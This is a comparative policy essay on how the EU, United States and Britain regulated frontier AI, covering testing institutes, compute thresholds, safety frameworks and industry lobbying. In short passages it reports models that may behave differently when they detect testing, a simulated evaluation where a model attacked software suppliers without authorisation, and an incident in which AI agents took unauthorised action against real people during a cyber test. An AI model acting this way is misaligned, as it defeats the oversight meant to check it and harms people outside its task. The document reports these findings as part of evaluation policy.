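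Critics also questioned how deep the access went. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the British testers probably had only the shallowest access, because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. Testers who can only send ordinary requests may miss abilities that users later bring out with more time and newer methods. Access has also varied between companies. In a later study of whether models would sabotage safety research, the British institute could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not GPT-5's. The institute is still not told how companies train their best models.

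In the EU, a company cannot lawfully refuse an evaluation by the Commission under Article 92 of the AI Act. But the Act mostly covers models already on the market, so the article does not guarantee a test before release. By late November 2026, the Commission had not announced an evaluation of its own.

Voluntary access has sometimes worked faster than legal powers. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and kept it from the public because of its hacking abilities, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing. It published findings six days later. The AI Office, whose powers were not due to take effect for another four months, got no access. But Anthropic decided who could test Mythos and could have excluded the British institute too.

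### The international network

Ten countries and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. It had ten members by then, according to UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*.

The network was meant to let countries share the work of testing and to make it simpler for a company to deal with several governments. But by October 2024 only the British institute had published substantial evaluations, and Japan's institute planned to use research from other countries and do none of its own. The AI Office was the only member that would gain enforcement powers.

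In July 2025 the network's members jointly tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity problems. That December they dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. The new name is more accurate, because the members can agree on how to measure a model but none of them has to act on the result.

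### New names in London and Washington

The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Some observers concluded that it would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech.

UK AISI's work changed less than its new name suggested, because its main published tests of 2024 had already concentrated on security. It also kept studying loss of control, including whether models detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, which would undermine every other test. In September 2026 it published an evaluation showing that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In July 2026 Andy Burnham abolished the science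 department and moved the institute into a new department for the prime minister and Cabinet.

The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". NIST (2025) told its staff that the centre would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. SSTI, an organisation that follows American science policy, lists voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers among the centre's tasks. The Commerce Department also wanted the centre to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, which fits poorly with its role as a partner of the AI Office.

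The centre kept testing models and working with the British, and it now also examines Chinese competitors. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, according to NIST, and later Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In October 2026 it changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with the Trump administration's new term for AI. An institute without a statute can therefore survive a change of government, but the new government can decide whose interests it serves.

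The models improved so quickly that the 2024 scores were soon out of date. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models had begun to complete cyber tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. They succeeded at over 40% of hour-long software tasks, up from less than 5% in late 2023. The UK government reported at the same time that safeguards were improving, but that testers could still bypass them in every system they had tried.

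### Too close to industry, or one body too many?

The institutes needed people who understood frontier models, most of whom worked for the companies that build them. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining the government and so missed a large gain, as the company's value has risen from about $4 billion in early 2023 to perhaps $900 billion. The sale dealt with his conflict of interest, but the institute still depends on companies that can refuse to give it access to their next model. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," and added that this was hard to avoid under a purely voluntary system.

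Araujo and colleagues describe the relationship with industry as productive but a possible threat to impartiality. They also give the main counterargument, that a government body answers to the public and so is harder for companies to capture than an industry-run testing scheme. The institute's recent record partly supports this. In 2024 it identified models by colour, but in 2026 it published unflattering results about a named OpenAI model. A legal right to test would still protect impartiality better than good intentions, because the institute could then criticise a company without risking access to its models. In 2024 Labour promised to make the testing agreements binding, but it has not done so.

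The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, raised a different objection in May 2024, arguing that developers can game such tests and that testing a model on its own reveals little about the harm it might do in a school or a hospital. The safety institutes largely accept this, which is why their reports include so many warnings. But a model that can help with a cyberattack is dangerous wherever someone uses it, so testing the model alone makes more sense for the risks the safety institutes chose than for bias in hiring.

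Testing can also be dangerous. During one of UK AISI's routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations. The institute itself disclosed the incident, but a body that tests dangerous systems should have to meet safety rules too.

The criticism that the institutes duplicated existing work is strongest for standards. International standards bodies already existed, NIST had a separate programme for assessing AI, and Britain had an AI Standards Hub led by the Alan Turing Institute. Some critics would also have preferred to work through the United Nations, which includes China and many developing countries that had no institute.

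The objection that the institutes duplicated work is much weaker for testing. Before 2023, companies and a few small non-profit groups did almost all the safety testing of frontier models. The British and American institutes did overlap with each other, since both tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 for cyber skills. But they used different tasks, and in November 2024 the new Claude model scored slightly below the best older model on the American puzzles and above it on the British ones. Readers with only one institute's result might have trusted it too much.

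## Which design features did the three take from one another?

Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes within a week of each other in the autumn of 2023, and the same threshold, 10^26 operations, appeared in American and European texts within a month. The governments may have been copying one another, but their officials were also reading the same research, meeting the same companies and attending the same summits. The dates alone are not enough to distinguish copying from these shared influences.

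Borrowing counts as documented when a text or an official names the source. Two measures have a common source when both draw on the same paper, company practice or international agreement. They are only similar when nothing but timing connects them. Legal texts rarely credit a foreign government, so where nobody names a source, shared wording can be evidence of a link. Two drafters are very unlikely to choose the same ten words in the same order by chance.

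### The compute threshold

The British white paper of March 2023 raised the possibility of reporting duties for models "over a certain size". In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on how governments might regulate the most capable models, suggested that one simple approach would be to treat any foundation model trained with more than, say, 10^26 FLOP as potentially dangerous. It also proposed that the threshold could fall by a formula as models improved on standard tests, to allow for better algorithms. Neither the Americans nor the Europeans adopted such a formula.

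Biden's order of 30 October 2023 set a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and the Spanish presidency put the same number in its compromise text on 28 November. The Council of the EU's note containing that text (16097/23) does not mention the American order in its covering pages or annexes, and no negotiator appears to have credited the order publicly.

The EU was also planning a compute threshold before Biden signed the order. On 24 October, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with three AI companies, objected to a Spanish plan to define "very capable" models by computing power. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a lobbying paper from the same month, made a similar objection. The EU therefore did not take the idea of a compute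 threshold from the order, though it may have taken the number.

The number may equally have come from the July paper. RCG, a think tank that studies catastrophic risks, urged the EU's negotiators to define frontier models by compute, and its *AI Act Trilogue* refers them to an appendix of that paper. This shows that the research reached the European debate, but not that officials took their number from it. A common source is the most likely explanation, but direct copying is also possible.

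The Spanish text would also have put a model in the top tier if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it, even if it fell below the compute threshold. The origin of this second number is much clearer, because the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, which regulates the largest online platforms, also uses 10,000 business users as a threshold. Both texts require a company to notify the Commission when it crosses a threshold, and both let it present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it should "exceptionally" be exempt from the rules. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, likewise traces elements of the compromise to that law and to its companion, the Digital Services Act. In the final AI Act, the number of business users no longer puts a model in the top tier automatically.

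The compute threshold changed in the last days of the talks. On 1 December Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that studies foundation models, still described the Council as divided. The deal of 9 December set the threshold at 10^25. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) thought even this was too high, and wrote in a statement that day that, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant "to capture the most advanced models". A threshold of 10^26 would not have done this, because it would have left the top tier empty.

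*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes a threshold above the frontier, which it puts at 10^26, from one at the frontier, which it puts at 10^25. The first concerns models with new abilities that are hard to predict, while the second covers models that may already be dangerous. So even if the Spanish presidency did take its number from Washington, the negotiators ended up with a different kind of threshold.

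California more clearly borrowed from Biden's order. SB 53, the state law of September 2025, covers models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", exactly the words used in Biden's order. Trump had revoked the order eight months before Governor Newsom signed the law, so the threshold remained in American law only because California had copied it.

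*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as an emerging standard. That is true of American proposals but not of the EU. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. A tenfold increase would return the EU to 10^26, the number in the Spanish draft.

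### The safety institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on 1 November 2023, six days after Sunak had announced the British one. The next day, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) presented both institutes as the result of a decision he had taken "along with Vice President Kamala Harris". Biden's order, signed two days before Harris's announcement, had told NIST to write guidance on testing but did not mention an institute.

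Araujo and colleagues report that people typically credit Britain with the AI safety institute model. They trace it to the taskforce that ministers announced in April 2023, and write that the process leading to Bletchley "heavily influenced" the American and Japanese institutes. That is good evidence of borrowing, although Sunak, who had every reason to make Britain look like the leader, described a joint decision. The Americans probably borrowed the institute's name and form and used them for technical work that NIST was already taking on.

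The case for British influence on the EU's AI Office is much weaker. The EU had been designing institutions to govern AI since 2021, and the Council's version of the AI Act already provided for "Union testing facilities". On 7 November, five days after the Bletchley summit ended, the Spanish presidency proposed that the Commission alone should investigate foundation model developers and enforce their duties, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The British institute never had such legal powers.

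The AI Office has a safety unit that evaluates models, and it began a technical dialogue with the American institute in July 2024. But this later cooperation does not show where the idea for the unit came from, and no public document attributes it to the UK.

### The list of dangers

The risks in Recital 110 of the AI Act are the part of the EU's rules for models with the best-documented foreign origins. The recital describes them as risks that "international approaches have so far identified". It does not name those approaches, but they are easy to identify from its wording.

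| Words in Recital 110 | Earlier texts with the same or nearly the same words |
|---|---|
| "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | White House promises, July 2023; G7 code, October 2023 |
| copies of themselves, "self-replicating" or "training other models" | G7 code; the White House promises mention only self-replication |
| "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" | G7 code |
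| "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 |

The list began as an instruction to American companies about what to look for when red-teaming their models. The G7 countries adopted it in their Hiroshima code that October and added interference with critical infrastructure and the chain reaction that could affect a city, as the copy published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs shows. The European Commission's text of the recital repeats those additions almost word for word. The EU takes part in the G7, so it had helped negotiate some of the language it later put into its law.

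At the time, Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* described the code as tacitly endorsing the controversial view that AI might threaten humanity as nuclear war does. Less than a year later, a version of the same warning appeared in a recital of a European law, though recitals only guide how courts interpret a law and create no duties themselves.

The EU probably also took its definition of the top tier from the Bletchley Declaration. In October 2023, the Spanish presidency's report acknowledged that there was no widely accepted definition of a very capable foundation model. By 28 November, the presidency had a definition based on the phrase "match or exceed". The same phrase appears in the Declaration, which the UK government had published at the start of the month and which Spain and the EU had both endorsed. The shared phrase would be weak evidence alone, but the timing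 and the endorsements make borrowing likely. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 used the phrase again, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes in a review of competing definitions.

In practice, the EU's list has since moved closer to the American and British ones. Recital 110 also covers bias, discrimination and disinformation, but drafts of the Code of Practice made tests for some of these risks voluntary. Current and former lawmakers protested in a letter that Fortune (2025) published in full. They feared that AI providers with extreme political positions could distort European elections. Brando Benifei, the letter's first signatory and a negotiator of the Act for the Parliament, suggested that the political climate might have contributed to the change.

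The final Code names four dangers that every signatory with a top-tier model must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first three also appear in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Nobody has shown that American pressure caused the overlap, and the Code's drafters might have chosen these three anyway because evaluators had more developed tests for them.

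### Red-teaming and model evaluation

OpenAI published the results of outside red-teaming for GPT-4 in March 2023, before any of the three governments proposed to require it. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 called for evaluation with independent experts. In July, companies promised the White House that they would do both internal and external red-teaming, as SSTI recorded at the time.

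The Spanish plan of October 2023 went further than either. It would have required all developers of foundation models to document their internal red-teaming, and the most capable models would also have been tested by outsiders vetted by the authorities. Biden signed his order six days after the European AI Forum described this plan, but the order only required companies to report their results, so neither government needed the other's example.

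The EU nearly dropped its red-teaming requirement during negotiations. On 7 November the presidency still wanted adversarial evaluations of the most powerful models, but three weeks later its compromise mentioned red-teaming only as something to document "where applicable". The December deal restored the requirement for the top tier of models.

In July 2023, Google promised the White House that it would use outside red-teamers, but in October it told EU lawmakers that "mandates for universal red-teaming by external parties are disproportionate". It argued that the industry had no settled standards for such tests, that qualified testers were scarce, and that a tester who worked for several companies might learn the secrets of each. It wanted developers to disclose their methods instead of their results. These concerns were reasonable at the time, but they also applied to the promise Google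 had made voluntarily.

The European AI Forum complained that the Spanish plan for outside testers was unclear, but then proposed regular external red-teaming for companies that kept their models closed. Companies that published their models and risk documentation would face no further duties. Several of the Forum's allies were small developers competing with closed American models, so the proposal would have put most of the burden on their rivals.

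The Act does not specify whether outsiders must do the adversarial testing. The Code restored part of the Spanish idea by requiring signatories to bring in independent evaluators for their most capable models. It exempts models similar to one already shown to be safe and companies that cannot find anyone qualified.

### Safety frameworks

The safety framework began as a company policy and became a legal requirement in two years. It started with Anthropic's policy of September 2023 and spread to the British guide and the Seoul commitments, then to the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025 and California's SB 53 that September.

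In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature described frameworks as a best practice that major developers had already established voluntarily, and said a law was needed because not all of them disclosed enough. In the EU, Article 56 requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when codes are drawn up. The article does not mention Seoul, but the Code's central document, a "Safety and Security Framework", closely follows what companies had promised there.

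The procedure for writing the Code came from the EU's own law. The Digital Services Act already required the Commission to "encourage and facilitate" codes of conduct for online platforms, and the AI Act repeats the phrase. As with the compute threshold, the EU applied internationally circulating ideas through regulatory mechanisms it had built for technology companies a year or two earlier.

The three texts differ most in what happens after a company has written its framework.

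| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | California's SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Voluntary to sign; a way to meet duties backed by fines | Law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Who must have a framework | Companies that signed | Signatories with a model in the EU's top tier | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue |
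| Risk thresholds | The company sets them and explains how | The company defines measurable tiers and justifies them | The company describes how it defines and assesses them |
| When risk is too high | "In the extreme", do not develop or deploy | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | No duty to stop |
| Who sees the framework | The public, except for sensitive details | The AI Office sees it in full; the public gets a summary if needed to manage the risk | The public, except for sensitive details |
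| Outside evaluators | Explain their role, "if at all" | Required, with exceptions | Describe how the company uses them |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | None | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The Code is stricter than the Seoul commitments on nearly every point. It requires a signatory to conclude that the risks are acceptable before proceeding and to explain its reasoning to the AI Office, whereas the Seoul commitments make stopping a last resort for extreme cases.

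SB 53 is stricter than the Seoul commitments in a different way. It fixes their main defect, which is that nobody could enforce them. A large developer must publish its framework, follow it and not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If a company ignores its own framework, California's attorney general can take it to court.

But SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because it sets no maximum level of risk and a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, much as the Seoul commitments allowed. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it did not require the company to keep that pledge.

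These later rules combine compute thresholds and capability thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats separately. In both the EU and California, compute now helps determine which companies must have a framework, and the framework's capability thresholds determine what those companies should do next.

### The definition of an AI system

The OECD adopted a recommendation on AI in May 2019, which Cole (2024) describes as an influential reference point for later rules. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Congress put nearly the same definition into a law on AI research that took effect in January 2021, and Biden's order refers to that law. The Commission's bill of April 2021, in the text kept by EU Monitor, also includes the OECD's phrase about human-defined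 objectives.

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, in the final weeks of talks on the European Union's *AI Act*. The December deal followed the OECD's approach, according to SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Under Recital 12 of the *AI Act*, the definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations. California's SB 53 also uses the OECD's revised wording, including the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives".

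Britain is the exception, since its 2023 white paper defined AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, and left regulators to interpret them. Yet Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain belonged to the groups that developed the OECD's principles, and its government reports drew on those principles for years.

This common source is well documented, but it matters little for frontier AI. The definition determines whether something counts as AI, and a large language model counts under every version. The disputes were about which models should have extra duties, which the OECD text does not address.

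### What did not travel

The United States and the United Kingdom did not adopt the EU's AI fines based on worldwide turnover. The Spanish draft of November 2023 left the percentage blank, but fines of this kind were already standard in European data protection and platform law. Neither Biden's order nor SB 53 uses turnover to set a penalty. For a company with revenue of €100 billion, the EU's maximum fine is thousands of times larger than California's maximum for a single violation.

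Neither the EU nor the UK copied the American use of the Defense Production Act, an emergency production law. The president used it to require information from companies without a new statute. The EU was already writing a statute, and British ministers did not want mandatory reports at that stage. The American duty to report large computing clusters also had no counterpart in the AI Act or the British white paper.

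California may have borrowed the EU's requirement to publish a summary of training data. In September 2024, two months after the AI Act's publication, the state enacted AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they used. But AB 2013 does not cite the EU, and artists and publishers were pushing lawmakers in both places towards the same requirement, so there is not yet enough evidence to say that California copied it.

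The three mostly took numbers, definitions, lists and organisational forms from one another. Officials can copy these quickly from a foreign text. Fines and compulsory reports were much harder to copy because they need domestic legal authority.

### Did Europe's market spread its rules?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how the size of the EU's market lets it set rules for the rest of the world. Companies that want European customers follow EU rules and often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Foreign governments may then adopt similar laws, partly because their own companies are already complying.

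In a November 2023 note published by the Council of the EU, the Spanish presidency predicted that the AI Office would become "an international reference point for AI governance", as the first body in the world with power to enforce rules on general-purpose models. By December 2026, neither Britain nor the US federal government had created an equivalent.

Most of the features traced here moved in the other direction. The list of dangers reached the EU from Washington through the G7, the definition of the top tier probably came from Bletchley, and the safety framework started at a company in San Francisco. Haber (2024), who ran an AI security company, argued in *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act* that Biden's order and the British summit had ended the EU's usual dominance in technology rules. He described governments racing more than copying one another, but a race would also explain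 why the EU was willing to use foreign material late in its negotiations.

Market size is an especially poor explanation for Britain's influence. Ritchie and colleagues write that the UK lacks the EU's "market-shaping power", yet others copied its safety institute and probably a definition that is now in European law. Britain gained this influence by hosting a summit, hiring experts and publishing drafts when other governments were looking for ideas.

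The Brussels effect is more plausible for companies than for governments. A developer usually trains one model for all its markets, so a risk assessment written for the AI Office also covers the model that Americans use. A company that sells in Europe has little reason to write a completely separate framework for California. But withholding a model from a market is easier than training a second one. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release a forthcoming multimodal model in the EU because it found the rules unpredictable. When a company does this, European law doesn't change the product it releases elsewhere.

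It is also too early for a fair test. The EU's duties for models did not begin until August 2025, so market pressure could hardly have shaped American or British choices in 2023. In November 2026, David Sacks attacked a proposed American threshold of 10^25, the same number the EU uses. The match alone is no better evidence of borrowing than the 10^26 in the Spanish draft. But if Congress adopted the threshold and cited the AI Act, that would be the first documented case of the United States taking a frontier rule from the EU.

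| Feature | First use | Later uses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^26 | July 2023 research paper, as an example | Biden's order, October 2023; Spanish presidency draft, November 2023, lowered to 10^25 in December | Probably a common source; no EU text cites the order |
| The same threshold in California | Biden's order | SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed); SB 53, 2025 | Strong: identical wording |
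| Safety institute | UK, October 2023 | US, November 2023; Japan, February 2024 | Strong: Sunak's statement and later research |
| Safety unit in a regulator | EU AI Office, 2024 | None | Only a similarity to the British and American institutes |
| List of dangers | White House promises, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023; AI Act, Recital 110 | Documented: the recital credits "international approaches" and repeats their wording |
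| "Match or exceed" definition | British and Bletchley texts, autumn 2023 | AI Act; Seoul commitments, 2024 | Likely: short match in wording, close dates, shared signatories |
| Red-teaming and evaluation | Company practice, by March 2023 | White House promises; Biden's order; AI Act | Common source |
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | UK guide, 2023; Seoul, 2024; EU Code and SB 53, 2025 | Documented for SB 53; strong for the EU Code |
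| Definition of an AI system | OECD, 2019, revised in 2023 | US law and Biden's order; AI Act; SB 53 | Documented common source; Britain used its own definition |

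## Why did the three choose differently?

Commentators usually give six explanations for why the EU passed a law, the United States used executive power and Britain set up a testing institute. Each fits at least one of the three governments, so the useful test is how well it fits the others.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The EU already had a bill | A government regulates models if a suitable bill is already before its legislature |
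| Congress was divided | A government that can pass a law does so, and one that cannot uses executive power |
| Developers' location | The more leading developers a government has at home, the weaker its rules |
| Brexit and investment | Britain keeps its rules lighter than the EU's, whichever party governs |
| Company lobbying | The rules match what the companies asked for |
| Uncertainty about the risks | Governments wait until they understand the risks, and then legislate |

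### The bill already in progress

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, traces the European Parliament's debate on general-purpose AI to the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 the two members steering the bill proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. They only had to amend the Commission's 2021 proposal, whereas American or British officials with the same idea would have had to start a new one.

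The talks were also at a late stage, and the European elections due in 2024 put pressure on everyone to agree. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) reports that AI experts warned the German government on 28 November 2023 that a weakened or failed Act would be "a historic failure". Without the bill, the EU might have had something like the White House promises. In 2023, Google's chief executive met the commissioner Thierry Breton to announce a voluntary "AI Pact", meant to cover the period before the Act applied.

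But having a bill in progress did not determine what the EU would put in it. France, Germany and Italy wanted to pass the AI Act without binding rules for foundation models. Britain also had a bill, on data protection, that lawmakers could have tried to use to regulate AI. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2023 debate on it in which Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. Ministers preferred to leave AI to existing regulators.

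### Older habits of regulation

The EU also had a head start, having proposed a general AI law by 2021, when the British and American governments had not. Many scholars attribute this to regulatory tradition. Anu Bradford, for example, describes European technology law as driven by fundamental rights and American policy as driven by markets. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, dispute her description of Europe, arguing that EU lawmakers use the language of rights but mainly want to manage risk and keep a union of many states stable. The AI Act's rules for models fit that argument fairly well, because Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and gives individuals no new rights.

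Both accounts imply stricter rules in Europe. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) forecast this three months before ChatGPT came out, based partly on differences in product safety regulation. Because the forecast came first, it is better evidence than an explanation offered afterwards.

Tradition is less useful for explaining what the United States did in 2023. Raul and Mushka (2024), in *The U.S. Plans to 'Lead the Way' on Global AI Policy*, note that Congress had never passed a comprehensive law on social media or search. They see Biden's order as a departure from that record, made partly because Washington had let Europe set the rules on data privacy and did not want to do so again. Trump repealed the order 15 months after Biden signed it, and a tradition that changes over decades cannot explain two reversals so close together.

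### A divided Congress

In 2023 and 2024, Republicans controlled the House of Representatives and Democrats controlled the Senate. On the day Biden signed his executive order on AI, he and his allies acknowledged that it could not replace a law. "We still need Congress to act", Biden said, according to MeriTalk's *Eyes Turn to Congress for Action to Reinforce AI Order*. Chuck Schumer promised legislation that would go further "in ways that an executive order can't", according to Washington Technology's *Biden signs AI order but stresses need for legislation* (2023). White House officials told NPR that it was up to Congress to provide the missing enforcement power, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2023).

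These statements are good evidence that executive power was a second choice, but weaker evidence that the White House wanted a frontier AI law like the EU's, because the bill Biden asked for in that speech was about companies collecting personal data. Some of the disagreement in Congress was about how dangerous AI was. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator drafting AI legislation with Schumer, said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) that there was "not a national emergency" on AI.

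Split control of Congress cannot fully explain even the US approach, because the deadlock continued after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers in 2024. Everett (2025) reported in *AI regulation delays plague Congress* that a proposed ban on state AI laws had divided Republicans. In 2026 a Republican and a Democrat released a 296-page federal AI bill, but only as a discussion draft, according to the Pelican Institute's *Real Action on Artificial Intelligence*.

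Political division does not explain why Britain did not legislate. Rishi Sunak had a parliamentary majority and Labour later won a larger one, so either government could have passed a law. The EU was so divided that the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting in November 2023, but it still passed the AI Act a few months later.

### Developers at home

The location of developers seems to explain only part of the difference. Most leading developers are American, and Congress has passed no frontier law, while the EU had few developers and passed the strictest rules of the three. Britain fits this pattern badly. Its most important AI company, DeepMind, belongs to Google, so Britain had less to protect than the United States. Yet it was the United States that imposed a reporting duty, in January 2024, before any of the EU's duties for models applied.

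California is a stronger counterexample to the location explanation. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) calls arguably the strictest AI regulation, even though most leading developers have their headquarters in the state. Governor Newsom's veto gives the explanation some support, though he signed a lighter frontier law a year later. South Korea, home of the AI developer Naver, also has a comprehensive AI statute, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

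Who in government makes the decision may matter more than where the companies are. California's legislators passed the bill and the governor vetoed it. In the EU, the Parliament pressed for binding rules, while national governments that hoped for their own AI champions resisted. In Britain, a parliamentary committee asked for a bill and ministers declined to introduce one. Presidents, governors and ministers get more of the blame than legislators do when investment goes elsewhere, so they may listen more to developers. But in Washington the president acted and Congress did not, so this is at most a tendency.

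### Brexit and the competition for investment

British ministers themselves linked the UK's approach to its departure from the EU and to competition for AI companies. Oliver Dowden, then the technology secretary, wrote in 2021 that leaving the EU gave Britain "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation". In its March 2023 white paper, the UK government repeated that Britain was now free to choose its own approach, and predicted that this approach would be a "strong incentive" for foreign AI companies to set up there. Emmanuel Macron cited the same rivalry in arguing against the EU's rules. In December 2023 he complained that the British would not be subject to them, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023).

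The British preference for light AI rules predates the EU's AI Act. In 2017 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, argued that overarching regulation of machine learning would be inappropriate, and in 2018 a House of Lords committee concluded that existing regulation was sufficient. Britain was still an EU member then, and there was no European AI bill to diverge from. In *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, Sanchez-Graells (2023) plausibly interprets the later British policy paper of July 2022 as an attempt to diverge from the Act.

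Labour's record also counts against Brexit as the main cause. Labour promised binding rules, won the election and then delayed them, although it had not campaigned on being different from the EU. Ritchie and colleagues suggest, as one possible reason, that it may have feared losing investment, particularly from American companies. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, came close to confirming this when he said that some of these companies were outspending the British state on innovation and that ministers should show "a bit of sense of humility". Concern about investment therefore fits both governments, unlike Brexit, which fits only the Conservatives.

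It is less clear that investors wanted no law. In its white paper, the UK government reported industry complaints that the lack of rules across sectors created uncertainty. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* described firms asking for clarity and oversight. Ministers may have been competing for investment by offering terms many businesses had not asked for.

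### What the lobbying evidence shows

Many of the same companies lobbied all three governments, so lobbying can explain the differences only if it worked better in some places than in others. Most of the evidence about lobbying comes from Brussels, where freedom of information requests have produced many documents.

In some cases, companies got what they asked for. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, and asked lawmakers to drop an amendment on AI-generated text and images that people might take for human work. The Parliament's text of June 2023 did not class general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and did not include the amendment. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported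 the EU's safety goals.

Companies also had far more access than their critics. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Meta sent governments a 134-page table of the rival drafts with its own wording in the last column. Four days before the plan for a top tier of models became public, Microsoft sent governments a paper responding to it.

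Companies with access to negotiators did not always get what they asked for. Google asked them to reject the top tier, but they kept it. Microsoft had more success when it asked them to remove references to independent experts, since the final Act does not specify that outsiders must test a model. The US government had suggested in August 2023 that such experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

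#### The case of Mistral

The best-known claim about lobbying is that Mistral AI, founded in Paris in the spring of 2023, turned France against rules for models. Several facts support it:

- In June 2023 Macron shared a stage with Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of the company, and promised to "invest like crazy" in AI, as Vanham (2023) reported.
- Cédric O, Macron's former minister for digital affairs, became Mistral's main lobbyist and helped to start an open letter against the Act that 150 European companies signed.
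- Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024).
- On 16 November Willison (2023) quoted Mensch as writing, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". A day later Macron called for a law that would "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). The joint paper with Germany and Italy followed on 18 November.

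This evidence shows that Mistral had access to Macron and that the two made the same argument at the same time, but not that France would have taken another position without the company. British ministers had made the argument in July 2022 and Microsoft had put it to the Commission in March 2023, both before Mistral was founded. France had also opposed the rules in a negotiating meeting on 10 November, before Mensch's remark. Dust's founder did not specify which announcement he meant.

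Macron had his own reason to object and needed little persuading, because he wanted a French competitor to the American companies. Critics also point out that in 2022, as a minister, O had said that "we need more regulation". The rules for foundation models that he attacked in 2023 did not yet exist when he said it, so his later opposition was not necessarily a convenient change of mind.

The German government had similar contacts with Aleph Alpha, a start-up that met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company argued that the law should cover only applications of models. Neither company's lobbying explains why Italy took the same position.

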